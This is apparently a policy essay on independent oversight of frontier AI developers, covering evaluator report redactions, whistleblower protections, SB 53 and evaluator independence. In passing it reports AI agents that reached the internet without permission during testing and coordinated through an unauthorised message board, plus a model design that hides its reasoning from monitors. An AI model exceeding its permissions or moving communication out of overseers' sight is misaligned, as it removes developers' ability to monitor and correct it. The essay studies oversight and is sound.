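In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators.

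Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they have a working relationship. OpenAI says it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It says that it removes confidential information as a standard practice and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. METR and Redwood couldn't disclose this in the summer pilot, so either this permission is newer than OpenAI implies or the pilot was an exception.

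The companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. If an evaluator finds a way to make a model help with a biological weapon, publishing the exact method would help people who want to build one. Anthropic also points to information about computing power and training, which rivals could use. A rival that copied a faster training method might build a dangerous model sooner, so commercial secrecy can help safety.

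However, a company with the right to remove secrets from an evaluator's report can also use that right to remove embarrassing findings, and outsiders can't tell which it has removed. The evaluator can tell, but she may not object because she wants the company to invite her back.

A commentary in Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold. The company could correct errors and supply more evidence. The published report would keep the evaluator's conclusion, give reasons for any redactions, and record any serious disagreement. The plan is sensible, but it would be hard to find a reviewer who understands frontier models and has no ties to the companies that build them.

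GAO handles disputes about wording by letting the audited agency comment on a draft of the report. It usually prints the agency's letter in the final report, along with its own reply, so the agency can make its case without editing GAO's text. AI evaluators could do the same when a company thinks a finding is unfair.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest example so far of how redaction works at an AI developer. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research. If AI speeds up AI development, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

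METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It was very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, about 80% by its estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

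One figure behind this came from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

Anthropic had been publishing its own estimates, some of them in system cards, the safety documents that come out with its models:

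| Source | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| The private version of that report | A central estimate just below 2, though a higher figure "seems plausible" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR, November 2026 | About 1.9 on Anthropic's index; about 2 overall |

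The system cards don't contradict METR, since 1.9 is consistent with "at least 1.5". METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anyone who looked only at public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

The two versions of the August report are more awkward for Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their wording. Anthropic told METR privately that its speed-up might have passed a factor of two, but the public version left out that possibility. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". However, Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

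The factor of two mattered because Anthropic uses the speed of its research to judge when risks are rising. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that METR submitted about 100 pages and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions.

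METR disclosed the redactions at the top of the report and quoted Anthropic's reason for them, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A table later in the report lists important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. This is far more open than the summer pilot at OpenAI, but METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

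The public version therefore includes some of the weakest evidence and leaves out much of the strongest. For example, it includes informal Slack polls in which employees thought Anthropic's latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gives those answers very little weight. Outside experts can't examine the stronger evidence, even though METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

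Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a road map and worsen the risks that concern METR.

He may well be right about the methods, but the same argument less clearly covers the size of the effect. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the redactions also limited METR's more detailed estimates of acceleration. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had commercial reasons to care what readers learned. This doesn't show that Anthropic made the wrong choice, but nobody outside the arrangement can check the decision.

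### Who would receive the notice?

If the government's "stop but notify" rule had applied to METR's report, Anthropic could still have withheld evidence, but only for reasons written down in advance. It would also have had to explain its decision to an outside body that could look at the evidence and object.

METR gave part of the notice by saying publicly that evidence was missing. In one way this is better than a letter to a congressional committee, which the public might never see. But a committee can read the evidence in confidence and decide whether Anthropic was right to withhold it, and the public can't. Who could do that for an AI company?

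One possibility is for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested and Mowshowitz endorses. A subpoena could get the full report, but a committee would first have to decide to seek it. The government rule is more useful because the notice arrives without anyone having to ask for it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could receive the notice with much less risk of a leak. Since the trustees have no stake in the company, they would probably judge well whether a redaction protected safety or just the share price. But investors acting together can remove the trustees, so the Trust shouldn't be the only recipient.

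California may offer the easiest route because its SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers may redact the safety documents the law requires them to publish, for example to protect trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. Legislators could extend this rule to evaluators' reports and require the company to send the office the unredacted report with its reasons for the redactions. The office would need to hire people who could judge a claim that a training method is too dangerous to reveal.

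Reno's 1998 decision also suggests a time limit on redactions. She deferred a report for about six months and then released it. Anthropic's redactions have no published end date. A training method that is a valuable secret today may be common knowledge in a year. Anthropic could agree to review each redaction every six months and restore any text that no longer needs protection.

### What a company's own safety team may say

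A developer's employees have much less freedom to publish than METR. Safety staff help write system cards and risk reports, but the company decides on the final wording. The public learned from METR about the private wording of Anthropic's August report. No frontier developer appears to have published a policy that lets its safety team release a finding without approval, or even record its disagreement in a system card.

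A general right to publish would probably be a mistake. Internal auditors at banks don't publish their reports, and engineers would tell a safety team less if they expected their words to appear in the news. The case for a right to escalate, meaning to take a problem over a manager's head, is stronger. But OpenAI's 2025 framework gives its advisory group no direct route to the board. The White House Accord promises internal checking teams such a route, but the commitment is voluntary. An employee who wants to take a problem beyond the board mostly has to act alone as a whistleblower.

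A developer could adopt its own seven-day letter. If the head of testing thought a problem was serious, she would write to the chief executive, who would have to pass the letter to the board's safety committee unaltered. The deadline for passing it on should be more like 24 hours than seven days, because a company can release a model in less than a week.

In May, before the Hugging Face break-in, a head of testing could have used such a letter to tell OpenAI's board that agents were reaching the internet without permission. But someone would have had to decide that the sighting was serious enough for a letter, and even inspectors general, who have better legal protection, rarely send them.

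A routine report is likely to catch more. Every month, the safety team could send the board's committee a list of unauthorised actions by agents and recommendations that managers hadn't carried out. Managers could add comments but not delete anything. The internet access that staff saw in May would have appeared on the June list unless they had stopped it, and nobody would have had to accuse a colleague or predict a disaster.

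The team could also have one narrow right to publish. In each system card, the head of safety would state in a sentence or two whether she agreed with the card's conclusion and whether managers had removed anything she considered important. This would reveal no trade secrets, and if she disagreed, an evaluator like METR would know to ask her why.

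## Confidential reporting by employees

A safety team can only list the problems it knows about. An engineer on another team may see AI agents reaching the internet, or suspect that the head of safety is hiding a bad result. She needs someone else to tell, and some assurance that she won't lose her job for telling them. Inspectors general run hotlines for such reports. AI developers have reporting channels too, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to offer an anonymous one.

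### How an inspector general's hotline works

If a mechanic at an American air base sees a colleague signing off safety inspections that nobody carried out, she can tell the Defense Department's inspector general by phone or through a web form. She can stay anonymous or give her name in confidence. If she stays anonymous, investigators may have no way to ask her follow-up questions.

Hotline staff check whether the complaint concerns the department and is specific enough to follow up, and they deal with urgent dangers first. The office investigates some complaints itself but refers many to another body, such as the Air Force's inspector general. That body should choose an investigator with no ties to the accused, and it must report its findings back to the office in the more serious cases.

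The law forbids an inspector general to reveal the name of an employee who reported a problem without the employee's consent, unless the investigation makes this unavoidable. Colleagues may still guess who made the report. If only three mechanics in a squadron work the night shift, questions about one night's inspections suggest that one of them did. An investigator can make guessing harder by checking the whole squadron's records.

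GAO reported in 2019 that the Defense Department's inspector general handled about 95,000 contacts from fiscal year 2013 through 2018, with eight confirmed breaches of confidentiality. That is a very good record, though the count excludes any breaches that went unnoticed.

Protection against retaliation works less well. If the mechanic's manager gives her a bad rating, investigators ask whether he knew about her report and whether he would have given her the same rating anyway. They confirm retaliation in roughly one in ten of the cases they investigate fully, and drop most complaints before that stage. It is unclear from these figures whether the rate is low because many complaints are weak or because retaliation is hard to prove. Investigations are also slow. Those into retaliation against military personnel that closed in 2013 and 2014 took 526 days on average, against a target of 180.

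A complaint can also fail because the employee told the wrong person. FBI employees used to be protected from retaliation only if they reported to a senior official or office on a short list. GAO examined 62 retaliation complaints that the Justice Department closed between 2009 and 2013. The department ruled for the employee in three and rejected at least 17 partly because the employee had told someone who wasn't on the list, such as a supervisor. Congress extended the protection to reports to supervisors in 2016.

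### The "urgent concern" route

Intelligence officers need a separate way to report problems because they often can't legally describe them to anyone who lacks a security clearance. A 1998 law lets them send an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general. The term covers serious abuses and violations of law in intelligence activities, but not "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters".

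A complaint tested the process in August 2019, when an intelligence officer alleged that President Trump had used a phone call to press Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival.

| Step | What the law requires | What happened in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The officer gives it to the inspector general | 12 August |
| Credibility | The inspector general decides within 14 days | On 26 August Michael Atkinson found it credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence |
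| Delivery to Congress | The Director forwards it to the intelligence committees within seven days | Maguire missed the deadline of 2 September and delivered it on 25 September |

Maguire had asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel for advice. Its lawyers decided that the complaint wasn't an urgent concern, because a president's call to a foreign leader isn't an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. Atkinson disagreed but couldn't overrule them, and the law doesn't let a court review the decision. The officer couldn't easily approach the committees directly either, because the law allows that only if the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately.

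The reporting channel still served one important purpose by alerting Congress. On 9 September Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, without describing it. The House committee's chairman subpoenaed it, and the public could read it by 26 September. Atkinson and Maguire never revealed the officer's identity, although some of Trump's supporters circulated a name. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

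An AI developer could adopt a notice like Atkinson's. If its lawyers think that an employee's report contains trade secrets or falls outside the policy, whoever runs the hotline could still tell the board's safety committee that a serious report exists, and the committee could ask to see it. Lawyers who work for the chief executive shouldn't have the final say on whether a report qualifies.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

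Until 2024, the most visible problem at AI developers was contracts that discouraged people from speaking at all. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn".

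OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy that October. Employees can report a problem through a company hotline, anonymously if they like, and the policy recognises their right to go to government agencies. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows any employee to use the policy to report a breach of the framework. The company promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional" action if the report proves true.

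Anthropic's May 2025 framework, since replaced, was more specific about where reports go. Staff could anonymously report a breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a report about that officer could go to a director instead. The officer had to update the board regularly on substantial breaches. Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

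Anthropic's version made the board more likely to hear about a problem, but the officer who received the reports also approved deployments. Neither company's framework assigned an outsider to investigate claims that managers had retaliated, so managers or people they chose would investigate them.

A hotline also does little for an employee whose warning has already reached executives. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. If this is right, OpenAI's leaders had missed the message board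 but had heard about the weak monitoring, and the two employees needed a way to reach the board of directors.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 provides part of that route by protecting frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester who checks whether a model can build weapons would qualify, but a product engineer who sees an alarming log probably wouldn't.

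The law protects two kinds of report. One is a report of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
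- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so she keeps her protection if she turns out to be wrong.

SB 53 also protects employees who report that the developer has broken the law itself. This protection is broad because the law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a framework commits the developer to a test before each release and managers skip it, an employee who reports this is protected even if the model turns out to be harmless. Unfortunately, employees have less to report if their company's framework is vague.

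Protected employees can report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the same kind of safety job who has authority to investigate or fix it. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who reported a problem monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share each report and their response with officers and directors, except anyone accused in it.

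The monthly update is useful because an employee who hears nothing can't tell whether anyone is investigating, and many hotlines don't provide one. The quarterly report to directors is too slow for an emergency. If someone had used the channel in late May to report agents reaching the internet, OpenAI could have waited until the end of August, seven weeks after the break-in, to tell its directors and still have met the deadline.

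If a developer dismisses a protected employee, she can sue. She has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This test is fairly generous to employees, but a lawsuit can still take years.

### The federal bill

Congress hasn't passed a similar national law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block.

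The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, a much larger group than SB 53 covers. They could report breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let foreigners steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger that AI poses to the public.

A different bill, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in draft in June 2026, could change California's rules. The draft included whistleblower protections, as Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported, but it would also override for three years state laws on how companies develop models. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the federal government would take over California's frontier safety law, among others. Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the safety provisions. If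 Congress replaced SB 53 with a weaker version, safety staff in California could lose protections they gained less than a year ago.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 September 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. The security staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

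OpenAI says an investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had discussed in public. The company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It hadn't approved the use of Signal, but says this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It generally keeps employment matters private and hasn't published details.

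Korbak and Balesni believe the real reason for their dismissal was their contact with outsiders. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's contact for that work. He says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI itself did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in.

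Balesni had been arguing that AI companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss his proposal, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. He wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed him and the other fired researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. He was less certain later, saying in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him hoped the cause was only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia".

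Wang's case is different. She says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her this access for recruiting. By her account, she asked to have it removed nearly a year earlier, later opened a sensitive email by mistake, and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem. All three deny leaking the Astra story or giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

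Nobody outside OpenAI can check these accounts against the evidence. The company hasn't released its findings, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. The deleted messages might have supported either side. An independent investigator could read the company's findings in confidence, establish which rules were in force at the time, and ask whether OpenAI had treated other employees the same way for using Signal. The House Democrats asked for answers by 13 November, but their letter doesn't legally require OpenAI to respond.

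The rules may have been unclear. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two advisory bodies, that the company was still developing its policies on outside contact during the Hugging Face investigation. They asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI could clarify the rules without conceding anything about the dismissals.

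The dispute also affects those evaluators, who need employees to talk to them. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outside groups or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be understandable, especially since OpenAI limits which employees Apollo may talk to freely.

SB 53 probably wouldn't protect an employee who warned METR, since METR isn't a government authority or a colleague, though a dismissed researcher could still sue over concerns he had raised inside the company. An employee who sees an embedded evaluator as the natural person to tell may therefore make the same mistake as the FBI employees who told their supervisors. California could fix this by adding evaluators with a formal agreement to the list of approved recipients.

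### Lawful but dangerous

Most whistleblower law was written for people who have seen a crime, such as a contractor submitting a false invoice. An AI researcher may instead think that her employer is about to do something legal but very dangerous. The signatories of the 2024 open letter complained that this gap kept ordinary whistleblower law from helping them.

| What the researcher reports | Ordinary California whistleblower law | SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
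|---|---|---|---|
| Managers at a large developer skipped a test that its framework promises | Protected, because SB 53 makes the framework binding | Protected | Only if a specific danger went unaddressed |
| Agents reached the internet during a test | Only if this seemed to break a law | Only if it seemed to create a catastrophic risk or breach the framework | Probably, if managers failed to respond to a specific danger |
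| A new design makes a model's reasoning hard to monitor | No | Uncertain, because the harm may be distant | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| The company is developing AI too fast | No | Probably not | Probably not |

(The SB 53 column assumes that she has a safety job and tells an approved recipient.)

The government has some experience with reports of dangers that break no law, because federal law protects employees who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". For example, in December 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep the parks and nearby roads safe. The Interior Department dismissed her the following year. A federal appeals court later held that whether such a disclosure is protected depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be.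 In 2011 Chambers won her job back.

Chambers' warning was easier to assess than most AI warnings. Everyone knows that accidents happen on badly patrolled roads, but experts disagree widely about whether a model might escape human control. A researcher who puts the chance of escape at 2% over five years might well lose under a test like the one in Chambers' case, because the harm she describes, though enormous, is neither likely nor close.

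If legislators protected any sincere technical concern, an engineer who lost an argument about a release could call her disagreement a safety report and become very hard to fire. Employers would reasonably object to that, and it may be why the urgent-concern law excludes disagreements about policy. A company also can't let each employee decide which of its secrets outsiders should see.

The law could protect employees who raise a wide range of concerns but limit the channels they can use. It could require only good faith for a confidential report to the board or to a regulator that can keep secrets, and strong evidence of danger for a public disclosure. A mistaken confidential report takes up some of the company's time, while a mistaken report to a newspaper may also expose a trade secret.

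The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for lawful decisions that one of its experts thinks are unsafe. The employee can file a "differing professional opinion", which goes for review to a small panel of people who didn't work on the decision. The employee can suggest people for one of the seats. A senior manager then rules on the panel's report, and the employee can appeal the ruling.

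In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lead inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a formal dissent known as a differing professional opinion. He argued that the plant should close until its owner showed that vital equipment could survive an earthquake on newly studied faults nearby. The commission rejected his argument in 2014 and published the case file. It still employed him then, as an instructor at its training centre.

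A developer could adopt this procedure without waiting for a new law. It would need to be much faster, since Peck's case took about a year, and a researcher's objection to a release is of little use after the release. The panel could report within a week, and the board's safety committee could receive the objection on the day she filed it. A panel of only company employees might still side with management, so one member should come from outside.

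## Expert knowledge against independence in staffing

The outside member of a review panel needs to know enough about frontier models to argue with the people who built them. Most people with that knowledge have worked for a frontier developer or want to.

Anthropic asks its outside evaluators for both expertise and financial and operational independence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The expertise includes recognizing when a test has failed because the model was only pretending to be aligned. Few people can do that, and Anthropic and its rivals probably want to hire most of them.

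Money, career prospects and shared ways of thinking can each make an evaluator less independent of a developer. Suppose a company's test for deception is too easy. An evaluator may play this down because the company pays her employer, or because she hopes to work there next year. Or she may not notice, because she learned to design such tests alongside the people who wrote this one. Changing who pays her, as in the Gujarat experiment, deals only with the money. A cooling-off period, which bars her from joining the company for a year or two, makes a job there less tempting. Shared ways of thinking are the hardest to deal with, because she may not know she has a blind spot and so can't disclose it.

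### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They work there every day, in an office that the owner must provide for free. Federal rules give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". This is close to the access Sam Altman promised evaluators in September. Plant staff must not tell others that an inspector has arrived.

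The commission employs the inspectors and restricts the shares they can own. Reactor owners cover most of its budget through fees, but an owner can't choose its inspectors or withhold the fee after a bad report. The commission has long limited inspectors to seven years at one plant so that they don't get too close to the staff. However, each new inspector has to learn the plant's quirks from the beginning.

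Many inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned about reactors in the Navy, so the commission can find experts who have never worked for a power company. AI has no close equivalent, because most people who know how to train a frontier model learned it at a company that sells one.

Working at a plant for years doesn't necessarily make an inspector lenient. Michael Peck had been the lead inspector at Diablo Canyon before he argued that it should close. But access to a plant doesn't guarantee that inspectors will recognize the signs of a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner. Rust and acid deposits had been clogging the plant's filters for years. GAO concluded in 2004 that the commission should have caught the corrosion but that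 its inspections had given it inaccurate and incomplete information.

### Bank examiners and the Beim report

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, Infobae reports. The record of those examiners is mixed.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and found that they deferred too readily to their bosses and to the banks. One told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Staff were also afraid to speak up, and the search for consensus weakened their findings.

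The banks didn't employ these examiners, so this is good evidence that examiners can be captured without being paid by the company they review. An examiner who spends every day with a bank's staff needs their help to find things, and may come to see the bank's problems as they do. Rotating examiners every few years is also far too slow to prevent capture that happens in three weeks.

Beim recommended hiring experts who would challenge the banks and encouraging those experts to do so. In 2011, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs. She said the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months because she wouldn't change a critical finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, citing poor performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, so no court decided who was right. If her account is accurate, hiring outspoken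 people does little good unless their managers support them. An evaluation organisation that wants to keep its access to a developer could also press its staff to change critical findings.

Congress has dealt more directly with the temptation of a future job. Under a 2004 law, a senior examiner of a large bank can't work for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. Agreements with AI evaluators can include a similar cooling-off period, which would also ease developers' worry about losing secrets to rivals. But a long ban would put off good candidates unless someone paid them while they waited.

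### Boeing's engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let some Boeing engineers approve parts of a design on its behalf. These engineers know the aircraft better than a government inspector could, and the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed them under a new arrangement with the agency. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them.

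Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software and described the result as catastrophic. Investigators for a House committee found that some of the engineers who represented the FAA knew about this test but hadn't told the agency.

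The investigators also obtained a survey that Boeing conducted in 2016. Of the engineers with FAA duties who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These engineers were supposed to represent Boeing's regulator, but they depended on Boeing for their pay and promotions and had learned there how to think about safety.

In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve individually each company engineer who certifies aircraft on its behalf, and it strengthened the rules against interfering with them. Four years later, an expert panel found that Boeing had improved how it managed these engineers but could still retaliate against them through pay and the ranking it used to decide whom to furlough. A developer that puts testers on its product teams and calls them independent would have the same problem.

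### How independent METR is

METR limits its financial dependence on AI companies by taking no money from them and refusing donations from frontier developers' employees. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and other individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. But it accepts large amounts of free access to the companies' models, which it uses for research as well as evaluations.

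Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid, as they are in larger, more established industries. Payment would let the field grow faster than donations do. But it would also give a small evaluator a reason to please its largest customer, unless the money came through a pooled fund.

METR competes with AI companies for staff. On its *Careers* page, it advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI labs. But base salaries don't include shares, which can be worth a great deal at a successful developer. People also move between evaluators and developers. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had worked at Apollo.

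A developer can also try to buy the evaluator. OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi relays. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. That speaks well of its motives, but an evaluator's founders and investors could gain far more from such an offer than from any audit fee, and a cooling-off period for individual employees wouldn't cover an acquisition.

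METR helped to develop the approach behind AI companies' safety frameworks, so when it assesses how well one works, it is partly assessing its own idea. It also grew out of an organisation founded by Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

None of this has stopped METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic. A more likely problem is that METR and the companies' safety staff will overlook the same things. METR studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents, so its staff may be less likely to notice that a chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it. A developer could reduce this risk by also hiring evaluators from other fields, such as clinical psychology or accident investigation.

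Donations also don't remove METR's need for access. METR (2026) explains that it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also approves individual members of assessors' teams in many cases. A company needs to run security checks on people who will see its secrets, but it could also use its power of approval to exclude a known critic. The owner of a nuclear plant, by contrast, can't turn inspectors away because they are unwelcome.

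### Can six people audit a frontier developer?

After Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell welcomes the agreement but thinks Anthropic's comparison with banks counts against the agreement, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of examined practice. METR's team will have to read risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing its own tests. In his experience, auditors of large computer systems find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and say little of value about the rest. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

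Krell is right that six people can't check everything, but they can still check a lot if they choose their own samples. A safety team that doesn't know which of its 50 test reports METR will read has a reason to do all 50 properly. This works only if METR picks the reports and can follow up on what it finds. Its conclusions should also apply only to what it examined, so finding no problems in the ten reports it read shouldn't lead to a claim about the whole company.

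More evaluators would help, but they would be hard to find. METR lists 27 technical staff besides its leaders, so a team of six equals more than a fifth of them. METR has also agreed to work at OpenAI. From 2028, Illinois's yearly audits will add to the demand for evaluators.

METR's secrecy rules make each evaluator harder to replace. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it may see its output. These rules protect the developer's secrets, but they also make it hard for colleagues outside the project to check the work. If only two people have read a set of transcripts and both make the same mistake, METR may have nobody else who can spot it.

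### The August 2026 investigation

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how badly the amount of material can overwhelm a small team. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, did the work. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all.

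OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, longer than Fortune reported, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on a list of seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end of the extra visits they had about 1,300, covering the vast majority of the agents that had used the unauthorised message board. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, usually referred to an agent that was organising much of the work. They had taken it for a stage in a project, and might have published that mistake if they had left after two days.

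They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If the average were two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 65 working years to read them all.

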